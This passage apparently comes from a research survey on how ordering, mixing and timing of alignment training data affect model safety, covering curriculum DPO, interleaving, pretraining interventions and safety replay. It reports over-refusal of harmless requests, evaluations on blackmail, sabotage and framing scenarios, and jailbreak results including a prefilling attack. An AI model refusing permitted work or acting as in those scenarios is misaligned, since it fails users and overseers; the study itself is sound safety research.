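5. Train on the easiest bucket with DPO, starting with its easiest pairs and gradually adding harder ones.
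6. Make the resulting model the new reference model, then move on to the next bucket.

The score in step 3 is the preference alignment margin,

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{l})$$

where the vectors e stand for the model's own response, the chosen response and the rejected response, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. If the model's response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.9, the margin is −0.5 and the pair is hard. Unlike Curri-DPO's ranking, this score puts pairs from different prompts on one scale.

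An easy pair here is one where the model already tends to respond safely, not necessarily one where people find the right answer obvious. The score is also rough because it depends on a single response per prompt and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens.

In step 5, every pair in the bucket has a rank d from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). At step t of T, the model trains on a random batch of pairs whose rank is no higher than

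$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

c₀ is the share of the bucket available at the start. If it is 0.1, training can draw on 51% of the bucket a quarter of the way through, 71% halfway through and 87% after three quarters. The pool grows more slowly as the pairs get harder. Kumar and colleagues used c₀ = 0.01, which gives a smaller pool at first but almost the same one after the first quarter of training. Although they call c(t) a competence function, it depends only on the step number, not on how well the model is doing. A teacher would more likely wait until the class had mastered one level before starting the next.

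Updating the reference model in step 6 makes it identical to the current model, so every pair in the next bucket starts with the same DPO loss as at the beginning of training and again has a substantial effect on the weights. The loss also penalises drift from the new reference rather than from the original model, so training can take the model further from where it began.

### Results on unfamiliar requests and attacks

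Kumar and colleagues tested the models on three collections of harmful requests unlike those in the training data. Averaged over the three models, with three training runs each, 23.5% of responses were harmful after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. The methods hardly differed on new pairs similar to the training data. Ordinary DPO ranked 83.6% to 88.9% correctly, and Staged-Competence ranked 85.3% to 90.0% correctly.

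The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training, also fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. One attack makes the model begin its response with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. It succeeded 60% of the time against Qwen3-8B after ordinary DPO and 23.5% of the time after Staged-Competence. The curriculum had made unsafe text less likely throughout the response, not just in the opening words, which may be why this attack worked less well. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.9 to 3 percentage points, and the models still almost never refused harmless requests.

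The method seems to have helped about equally with rare and common kinds of harm. The rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for kinds that were rare in training and from 16.5% to 4.4% for common ones, a cut of about three quarters in both cases. The paper emphasises the larger drop for rare kinds, but these had more room to improve.

Staged-Competence also needed less data. With 75% of the pairs, it matched or beat ordinary DPO on the full dataset, although this comes from a single run on each of two models. With 50%, it still beat ordinary DPO on LLaMA-3-8B but did worse on Qwen3-8B, where its average harmful response rate was 46%, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. The published comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO on 75% of the pairs, so some of the discarded data may have been redundant for any method.

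### How much of the gain comes from order?

Staged-Competence combines an easy-to-hard order with a growing pool and reference updates. Kumar and colleagues also trained models with only some of these components. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three collections of requests.

| Training method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
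| Ordinary DPO in random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Curri-DPO (buckets and reference updates, random order within buckets) | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Growing pool, no buckets or reference updates | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Sorting the pairs lowered the average by about four points, less than a third of the full improvement. Even this reduction is uncertain for Qwen3-8B, whose results varied a lot between runs. On one collection, ordinary DPO averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points across three runs. The growing pool made the biggest difference on that model, but on LLaMA-3-8B it did slightly worse than simple sorting.

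The growing pool does more than set an order, because it also changes how often the model sees each pair. Suppose that c₀ is close to zero and that batches come at random from the pool, as in the published algorithm. A pair of rank d enters the pool when t/T reaches d², and its chance of selection then falls as the pool grows. Writing s for t/T, the number of times the model sees the pair, relative to the average, is

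$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

In a stage with enough steps for five passes through the bucket, the model sees the easiest pair about ten times and a pair of medium difficulty about five times. It sees each pair in the hardest tenth about 0.5 times on average, so many of them never appear. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training less on difficult pairs, regardless of order. To test this, researchers could show each pair as many times as Staged-Competence does, but in random order.

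The reference updates could also make refusals stronger without a curriculum, because they let the model move further from its starting point. They can't explain the whole result, since Curri-DPO also updates its reference and did no better than simple sorting, but they may strengthen the effect of the growing pool. Kumar and colleagues didn't test reference updates with randomly filled buckets. They also didn't train any model from hard to easy, so their experiments can't show that the direction of the order matters.

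A developer whose model already has safety training should expect much smaller gains. On the ordinary releases of the same three models, harmful responses were already rare after DPO, and the curriculum's largest improvement was a drop from 6.7% to 3.8%. In a test on a larger, noisier dataset, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 58.5% to 23.2%, but the rate for LLaMA-3-8B fell only from 72.2% to 65.6%.

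### Pairs with a small quality gap

If training less on hard pairs is part of what helps, a developer might consider removing them. Pang and colleagues investigated this by training LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs at different levels of difficulty from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. The model did best after training on pairs with large quality gaps and worst after training on pairs with small ones.

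One reason may be that DPO tends to make both responses in a pair less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Two responses with a small quality gap are often very similar, so making the rejected one less likely can easily make the preferred one less likely too.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, orders the pairs from easy to hard. It applies DPO to the easy pairs first, then uses SFT on the chosen responses alone for the hardest pairs, which are the 7,387 with the smallest gaps, about an eighth of the dataset. Because SFT ignores the rejected responses, it avoids displacement.

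Whether this is an improvement depends on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a stronger model, MixDPO raised LLaMA-3-8B's win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. Adjusted for response length, the win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%. But on Arena-Hard, a similar test, it fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to how many pairs count as hard. When about half the pairs went to SFT, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 3.8%, much lower than with ordinary DPO.

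Pairs with a small rating gap deserve more care in alignment data than in general chat data. The gap may be small because the judge's ratings are noisy, and then the pair teaches the model little. It may also be small because two good responses differ in the one respect the developer cares about, like the two answers to the clinic manager. A developer who discards all small-gap pairs may end up with a model that doesn't forge records but also doesn't tell the auditor what is missing from them. Running SFT on the better answer would keep it in the training data but lose the contrast that shows why it is better. It makes more sense to check these pairs by hand, or with a strong judge model, before deciding what to do with them.

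### Random and reverse order as controls

If a curriculum beats ordinary training, the improvement may come from the order of the examples or from something else that changed along with it. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur showed how to tell these apart in a study of more than 25,000 image classifiers. They used a growing pool of examples, added from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random, and combined each order with 180 schedules for expanding the pool.

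Wu and colleagues found that none of the orders gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training on the two standard datasets they tested this way. The randomly filled pool did as well as the others or better, so any small benefit seemed to come from the changing size of the pool. The Staged-Competence experiments lack this kind of control. Wu and colleagues also found that similar networks learn images in much the same order even when the images are presented in random order. An explicit curriculum may add little because the network already learns the easy examples first.

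In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested the same question in language models. They generated arithmetic word problems where they knew exactly how many inference steps each solution needed, then trained models on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with six to eighteen. If mastering simple steps first helps a learner combine them, training from easy to hard should improve results on the longer problems. They also used logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and tried several orders, including hard to easy.

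No order consistently beat random sampling in either SFT or reinforcement learning. For example, Llama 3.2-1B solved 5% of ten-step problems before reinforcement learning, 60% after training in random order and 63% after training from easy to hard. On longer problems, the figures were 3%, 27% and 28%. Mordig and colleagues suggest that models may learn surface patterns rather than rules, in which case the order of examples should matter less than it does for people.

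Others have found larger effects but no consistently best order. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted by measures such as the number of reasoning steps and the model's uncertainty. When they sorted by reasoning steps, Llama 3.1-8B scored 70.9% on grade-school problems after training from hard to easy, 60.4% after easy to hard and 62.5% after random order. On competition problems, Gemma3-4B did best with the opposite order, scoring 25.8% after easy to hard, 21.7% after random order and 19.5% after hard to easy. Each test had only 512 problems, so chance can produce differences of a few points, and with so many combinations it will produce some large ones too. Jia and colleagues also report that models became less confident after training from easy to hard and more confident after training from hard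 to easy. A developer who wants a model to express appropriate doubt should therefore measure confidence as well as accuracy.

By contrast, *mR3* compared random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders for training reward models and found that easy-to-hard worked best on its validation data. Reward models judge responses instead of writing them, so this result may be more relevant to preference data than results on mathematics are, but it comes from only one training task and one validation set.

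Most pretraining studies test an earlier stage of training than fine-tuning, with far more data, but two help explain when order matters. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models for *Beyond Random Sampling* and scored the difficulty of text by features such as vocabulary and readability. With the better scores and schedules, curricula reached the final performance of random order in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Their lead usually narrowed by the end of training. An easy-to-hard phase followed by random order gave a more lasting benefit of up to 3.5%.

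Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found that sorting text by the variety of its verbs improved a small model's accuracy, and that reversing the order removed much of the gain. But sorting also changed when the model saw each source. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code near the beginning. The same could happen with alignment data. If most of the pairs a model finds difficult concern fraud, a dataset ordered from easy to hard will end mostly with pairs about fraud.

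### When is a curriculum worth trying?

Ding and Ye (2026) offer a useful explanation for these conflicting results in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They fine-tuned a small model on three tasks, using easy-to-hard order, random order, or a mixture of half curriculum and half random examples at each stage.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixture | Random |
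|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Writing code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

A strict curriculum ends with only the hardest examples, so it works well only if training on those also maintains performance on easier ones. Ding and Ye measure this with gradients, which give the direction and size of the change in weights that each kind of example calls for. If g_i is the gradient for easy examples and g_j the gradient for hard ones, the transfer from hard to easy is

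$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^{\top} g_j}{g_i^{\top} g_i}$$

A value of 1 means that a small update on hard examples helps with easy ones as much as training on the easy ones would. Zero means no effect, and a negative value means the update makes the model worse on easy examples. Transfer was strong in Sudoku, where the curriculum won, and much weaker in the other two tasks. When Ding and Ye used these measurements to decide how many easier examples to bring back, their schedule beat all three fixed ones on every task.

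Alignment developers could make the same measurement. Suppose the last third of a dataset consists of subtle dilemmas in which an assistant should help with a dangerous-sounding request. Training on these might improve the model's judgement in cases where it should clearly refuse, or it might make the model less likely to refuse in them. If transfer to the clear cases is weak or negative, the developer should keep some of them in the final stage.

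Wu and colleagues found that easy-to-hard order helped when some labels were wrong, and when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352. Hard-to-easy order did not have the same benefit. Wrong labels and short training are both common in alignment, since preference data contain many doubtful labels and fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. Wrongly labelled pairs are likely to look difficult, so a curriculum postpones them until the model has learned from cleaner data. With a growing pool like the one in Staged-Competence, the model also sees them less often. If this is why curricula help, carefully cleaning the data may achieve much of the same benefit.

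In a theoretical analysis of simple networks, *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) found that a curriculum helped only when a small relevant signal was hidden in a lot of irrelevant variation. Much alignment data fits this description, since a pair of responses may differ in length, tone and detail as well as honesty. Training first on pairs in which honesty is by far the most obvious difference could help the model learn the relevant feature before it is trained on subtler pairs. But the same analysis found conditions in which both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders helped.

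It is unclear whether any such advantage lasts in large models. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) found that beyond a certain size, making a network larger reduced the benefit of a curriculum. The differences Elgaar and Amiri found had also mostly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters, which are small by current standards. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, however, the advantage grew with size, from 1.6 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points in one with 8 billion, largely because ordinary DPO worked less well on the larger models. Each of these results comes from a single run.

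None of these experiments used a dataset of ethical reasons or tested models on agentic misalignment. Random order is the sensible default for such data, but a curriculum is easy to try because sorting requires no new examples. A fair trial would include a hard-to-easy version and a random version that shows each example equally often, with several runs of each. If the easy-to-hard version scores only a point or two higher, the time would be better spent improving the responses.

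## Mixing kinds of examples and timing alignment data

Shuffling a dataset also mixes different kinds of examples, so a dilemma about privacy might come between one about honesty and one about human oversight. Some teachers deliberately mix exercises this way, a practice psychologists call interleaving. The alternative is blocking, where students finish every exercise of one kind before starting the next kind.

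### Interleaving in people

In an experiment by Kornell and Bjork, participants studied landscapes by 12 painters, six by each. For half the painters, they saw all six paintings in a row. For the other half, they saw the paintings mixed with other artists' work. Participants then tried to identify the painters of landscapes they hadn't seen before, and they did better on the painters whose work had been mixed.

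*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 238 effect sizes from 59 studies that compared interleaving with blocking. The average effect favoured interleaving (g = 0.42), but it varied a lot with the material.

| Material | Effect of interleaving (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Explanatory texts | not significant |
| Words | −0.39 |

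In one of the word studies, participants tried to learn French pronunciation rules from words that follow them. There were too few word studies to conclude that blocking is generally better for words. The overall average may also be too high, since a correction for missing studies lowered it to 0.29. Alignment data look most like the explanatory texts, for which mixing could help or hurt. In one study from that group, mixing helped students who were using case descriptions, which are rather like ethical dilemmas, to learn to distinguish psychological disorders.

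Interleaving is usually thought to help because people notice what separates two categories when they see a member of each close together. Blocking makes it easier to notice what the members of one category have in common. In the few studies that varied the timing, interleaving had an effect of 0.73 when each item immediately followed the last, but a nonsignificant 0.22 when researchers left 10 or 30 seconds between items. Interleaving also helped more when the categories resembled each other, as the explanation predicts. But it also helped more when the items within a category differed from one another, whereas the theory as Brunmair and Richter first set it out predicted the opposite.

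### Why models need mixed data

During SFT, a model can't compare neighbouring examples. The loss for each example depends only on that example's text, and each update averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. Even when two similar dilemmas with different answers are in the same batch, the model doesn't read one while predicting the other.

Models also need mixed data because learning one task can overwrite weights that another task relies on. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and task A requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 while task B requires w₁ = −1. Setting w₁ to −1 and w₂ to 2 satisfies both.

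If we start both weights at zero and train in blocks, task A moves both to 0.5. Task B then moves w₁ to −1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The sum is now −0.5, which is further from task A's target than it was before any training. If we keep alternating between the tasks, the error on A after each round falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375, and the weights approach values that satisfy both tasks. Blocked training doesn't reach those values because it never returns to task A to correct the error caused by changing the shared weight.

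A real model has billions of weights and far more room for solutions that suit several tasks, but it can still forget the others when a long stretch of training covers only one.

### Learning in the weights and in the context window

A language model can also learn without changing its weights. If a prompt contains a few examples of a new task, the model can often work out the pattern and continue it, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) found that in-context learning and learning through weight changes can work best with examples in opposite orders.

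They first trained small networks to sort items with two features, such as the length and angle of a line, into two categories. In one version of the task, a simple rule such as "short lines belong to A" determined the category. In the other, the category depended on both features at once. Each network saw 16 items from each category, either in random order or one category at a time.

Networks that could learn only through their weights did better with random order in both versions. With blocks, their accuracy on category A fell sharply while they trained on category B. Russin and colleagues then trained other networks on many related sorting tasks until they could learn a new one from examples in their input, with their weights frozen. These networks did better with blocks when there was a simple rule. But their training tasks had also come in blocks, so this advantage came from the training.

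GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are better evidence because they had no such practice. Russin and colleagues gave them a puzzle in which an animal's colour determines one coordinate of its position on a five-by-five grid and its species determines the other. The prompt gave the positions of nine animals, which together covered all the colours and species, and the models had to place the remaining 16. Both models did this well, and they did better when the animals of one colour were listed together and those of one species were listed together than when the order was shuffled. Both did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that neither feature determined a coordinate by itself.

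Russin and colleagues suspect that models learn this preference from ordinary writing, where people tend to put related things together. Both models are old by current standards, and a grid puzzle has little to do with ethics. Even so, the results show that a developer still has to decide which examples should share a document and which should share a training stage, since shuffled training already provides the interleaving that learning in the weights requires.

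### What should share a document

When two cases are in the same document, the model can read the first while it predicts the second. The loss for the second response is then

$$-\log \pi(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)$$

Putting two similar cases in one document gives SFT something like the side-by-side comparison that seems to help students. For example, a document could describe a clinic manager who wants to add missing dates to consent forms, then a nurse who adds a late note to a patient's record and labels it with today's date. The cases look alike, but the nurse's note misleads nobody. Explaining the difference could help the model learn which feature matters.

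Putting related cases together can also reduce how much a model learns from them. When the networks in the sorting experiments could solve a task from the examples in their input, they made few errors, so training hardly changed their weights. A document with ten privacy cases that all have the same answer could have the same problem. After the first few cases, the model can predict the rest by following the pattern, which won't be in its input once it is deployed. Cases should probably share a document only when the earlier ones don't reveal the answers to the later ones.

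The kind of variation within a document also matters. Brunmair and Richter describe a study in which pupils learning fractions did better when the researchers mixed the types of task than when they mixed the types of diagram. Similarly, a document about record-keeping could vary the setting (a clinic, a bank, a school) or the correct advice. If only the setting varies and the correct advice is to leave the records alone in every case, the model might learn that it should always leave records alone. A developer could test this by training on the same cases in separate documents, in contrasting pairs and in random pairs.

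### Variety within a training stage

The argument for mixing data within a training stage is that it can reduce forgetting and keep the model from learning overly narrow rules. Kutasov and colleagues tested a low-effort way of making a stage more varied. They took the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, after supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments meant to teach harmlessness. Each environment consists of a situation for the model to respond to and a way of scoring its response.

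The original environments covered many topics but had much the same format. A user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, and there was either no system prompt or a short, simple one. The researchers left the user's message unchanged and added definitions for tools that the model never needed, along with a longer and more varied system prompt. That prompt might describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable.

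Mixing these environments with the original ones made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they present the result, and the more modest description is safer to rely on.

It's surprising that tool definitions help even when the model never calls a tool. One explanation is that the narrow rule "behave well in a chat" fits the training data less well once a few tool definitions are present. But tool definitions and detailed system prompts also make training look more like the test, where the model works as an agent with tools. The experiment can't show whether variety itself helped or whether the developers happened to add the features that the test contains. Adding variety that the test doesn't share, such as other languages or document formats,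 would help separate these explanations.

### Should values come first?

Developers normally teach a model language and facts first and values afterwards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that this makes the values superficial and easy to remove. They propose teaching a set of values from the first training token, by rewriting the pretraining data as the experiences of a single first-person narrator.

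In their example, the model would read an account by a narrator who is reading *Moby Dick* today, rather than just the text of the novel. It might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The material would go from simple to complex, starting with definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. An existing model that behaves well would rewrite the material.

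Aydin and colleagues expect that it would be harder for a model trained this way to use its skills against its values, because it learned them together. They acknowledge that someone would have to choose the values before training begins, and that companies may want a more neutral model they can adapt to many products. The proposal comes with no experiments, and its main support is an analogy with children, who differ from models in most of the ways that matter here. However, the claim about timing can be tested without rewriting everything from a first-person perspective.

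Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They used several interventions:

- They rewrote harmful web pages to keep useful facts and explain the dangers.
- They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.
- In some runs, they also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

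Three models received the interventions, one from the start of pretraining, one after 20% of it, and one after 60%. The two later starters trained only on text the researchers had classified as safe until their interventions began. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout and never received the interventions.

The safest starting point depended on how the model generated text at test time. With ordinary sampling, the model picked each token from the ten most likely ones. With SafeBeam, it developed several continuations in parallel, and the software repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. The table shows the safest starting point for each method.

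| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with automatically optimised text | little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model associating the tag with harmful content, so it makes sense that more practice with the tag helped. Sam and colleagues also found that earlier interventions made it easier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model may integrate safety lessons better once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, but their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

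A later start also means fewer safety examples, which confounds the comparison. A model that starts 60% of the way through training has only 240 billion tokens left, so it sees about 40% as much of the new data as a model that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't increase steadily with the number of examples. Their results show that more isn't always better, but they could also mean that a moderate number of safety examples is best, whenever they come. A fair test would give every model the same number of examples and vary only when they appear.

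The model trained only on safe text was the least safe when sampled normally right after pretraining. Withholding harmful material from a model therefore seems worse than presenting that material with an explanation, but developers who present it still have to decide when to do so.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence on timing in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated documents in which AI systems choose the right action in high-stakes situations, and added them at different points in training. They measured misalignment by asking the model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

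Adding the documents throughout pretraining reduced the rate of bad choices in the test scenarios from 45% to 9%. Many of these scenarios closely matched the documents, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning and preference training. After that, a model that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen about a tenth as many of them, only in the last 1% of base-model training.

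These results don't support starting from the first token. Late insertion also takes much less compute, since a developer can try several versions of the documents on one pretrained model. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well as an agent, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Neither team tested the first-person rewriting that Aydin and colleagues consider essential.

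### What survives the next stage

Early lessons are useful only if later training preserves them. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, much of the benefit of adding documents to pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with the added documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

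Later training slightly weakened the effect. Tice and colleagues think this is because their fine-tuning data covered a different kind of safety. The examples taught the model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests from users, whereas the documents were about AI systems that might deceive people or seek power. This fits the general pattern of forgetting, where a model is more likely to lose what it doesn't practise in later training.

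However, early data don't always have the expected effect. Tice and colleagues also pretrained a model on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, and after fine-tuning it did better than the ordinary model. They suggest that learning to recognise bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Their pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

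In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' opinions change after pretraining. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They repeated this at many points during supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples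 were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, so a developer should check ordinary instruction data for values as carefully as alignment data.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' answers much less, although some shifts were not trivial. On climate change, for example, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually differed in style or length and rarely in the values they expressed.

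A test of whether preference training could have a larger effect used 9,453 generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO training that favoured support for immigration raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 points. When the training favoured opposition, which had been rare after supervised fine-tuning, the model moved only part of the way towards it. PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, barely changed the answers in either direction, probably because its objective penalises drift from the earlier model. A developer who wants preference pairs to change a model's values therefore needs pairs whose responses differ in those values, and may still not fully reverse what the model learned earlier.

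Google DeepMind researchers similarly report that most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini, a commercial model, seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they warn against assuming it holds for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Values learned in one training stage can be lost in the next, even when the two stages have compatible aims. As described earlier, models that had learned a charter from documents mostly stopped following it after fine-tuning in which just 2% of the examples favoured profit. The values that Bhatia and colleagues measured may have survived preference training mainly because the preference pairs provided so little training signal to change them.

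### Mixing safety examples into later fine-tuning

Many companies take a released model and fine-tune it for their own tasks, often several times. This can make the model less safe even when none of the data is harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. They tried all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task.

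Both models complied with more harmful requests at the end of training than at the start, whatever the order of the tasks. On average, the compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. A task's effect depended on its place in the order. Training Llama on science questions raised the rate by about 5 percentage points when that task came first, and by 13 or 22 points when it came last. Training on three batches of code also made both models less safe, so the variety of tasks was not the cause.

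The obvious remedy is to bring back some safety examples during each new task, which researchers call replay. It extends interleaving across training stages. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 examples into the 5,000 for every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They compared two ways of learning from them, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x_r),\, z_r\big)$$

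The β term is ordinary SFT on the supplied responses, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. Instead of training the model to match those responses, the α term keeps its scores for each possible next token, f_θ(x_r), close to the original model's scores, z_r. Setting α or β to zero removes that term. The table gives averages over three of the task orders. The harmless requests here come from XSTest, a test whose questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

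| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral: harmless requests refused (%) | Llama: harmful requests answered (%) | Llama: harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Tasks and original scores | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

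The supplied responses almost eliminated harmful answers but made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. On a harder set of suspicious-looking questions, Mistral's refusals rose from 13% to 66%. Matching the original scores avoided most of this over-refusal but also preserved the original model's faults. That tradeoff suits Llama, which was already fairly safe, but not Mistral, which had answered about half the harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

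Scores on the three tasks were similar with all these methods, so a company that tests only its own tasks wouldn't notice the loss of safety or the unnecessary refusals. Changing the balance of the safety examples gives some control over the refusals. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the 70:30 mixture with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, while using both kinds of training. Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless questions then fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and its rate of complying with harmful questions rose by 1 to 6 points. They didn't vary the total number of safety examples, so 500 may be more than a model needs.

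A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has access to the original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes how the model can generate a replacement. The developer samples safety-related prompts, records the model's responses before fine-tuning, and mixes these pairs with the new task data. Like matching the original scores, this method can only preserve behaviour the model already has, so the developer should check the responses before training on them.

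Replay could also protect values that have little to do with refusing requests. A developer could set aside a few hundred examples that cover every principle in the spec and mix them into each later training stage. These examples should include cases where a principle doesn't apply, because a model repeatedly trained only on cautious responses is likely to become too cautious.

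## Targeting misconceptions: wrong examples, near misses and preference pairs

A model that refuses harmless requests has often learned a rule that is nearly right, such as "refuse anything that mentions poison". More examples of refusing real poisoners won't correct the rule, because it fits those examples too. Teachers have a similar problem with students' misconceptions, and have tried to correct them with texts that refute the error and worked examples that contain it.

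### How people learn from errors

A refutation text states a common error, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* (Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about blood entering a narrow section of a vessel. Many people think the blood slows down, as cars do when a road narrows. That is false, because blood is a liquid and can't be compressed. It speeds up, since the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time. Such texts are thought to work because readers can contrast the error with the correct idea while holding both in working memory (de Bruin, 2019, *Debunking myths in medical education*).

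Versteeg and colleagues tested whether the refutation itself matters. Half of 161 first-year medical students read texts like the one above, and the other half read the same explanations without the sentence about the error. Scores rose from 36% to 59% with the refutation and from 34% to 57% without it, so refuting the error added nothing measurable. Errors that students felt sure of were harder to correct, with students in the refutation group correcting 36% of these and 61% of the errors they had been unsure about.

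Hefter (2026), in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, found a clearer gain but used a weaker comparison. Psychology students rated statements about p-values and said how certain they were, which gave scores from −4 (wrong and certain) to +4 (right and certain). A 400-word refutation text raised the average from 0.2 to 1.1, or to 1.5 for students who first watched funny videos. The control groups' scores hardly changed. Those groups read about e-learning rather than p-values, so the experiment shows that the text helped but not that refuting the errors was the reason.

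Hefter tested the students right after they read the text, and such gains can fade. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, gave 64 trainee teachers refutation texts on common myths about education. Belief in the myths fell immediately, but 30 days later it was almost back to its original level. The texts had no clear effect on which teaching methods the trainees intended to use.

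Erroneous examples are worked examples with a mistake in them. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. The average effect was weak (g = 0.136), but it was larger when students were given an explanation of the error or asked to explain it themselves. In an algebra trial reviewed in What Works Clearinghouse's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), students who studied wrong solutions with the mistakes highlighted scored 55.3, against 50.3 for students who only solved problems. The trial had 81 students, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

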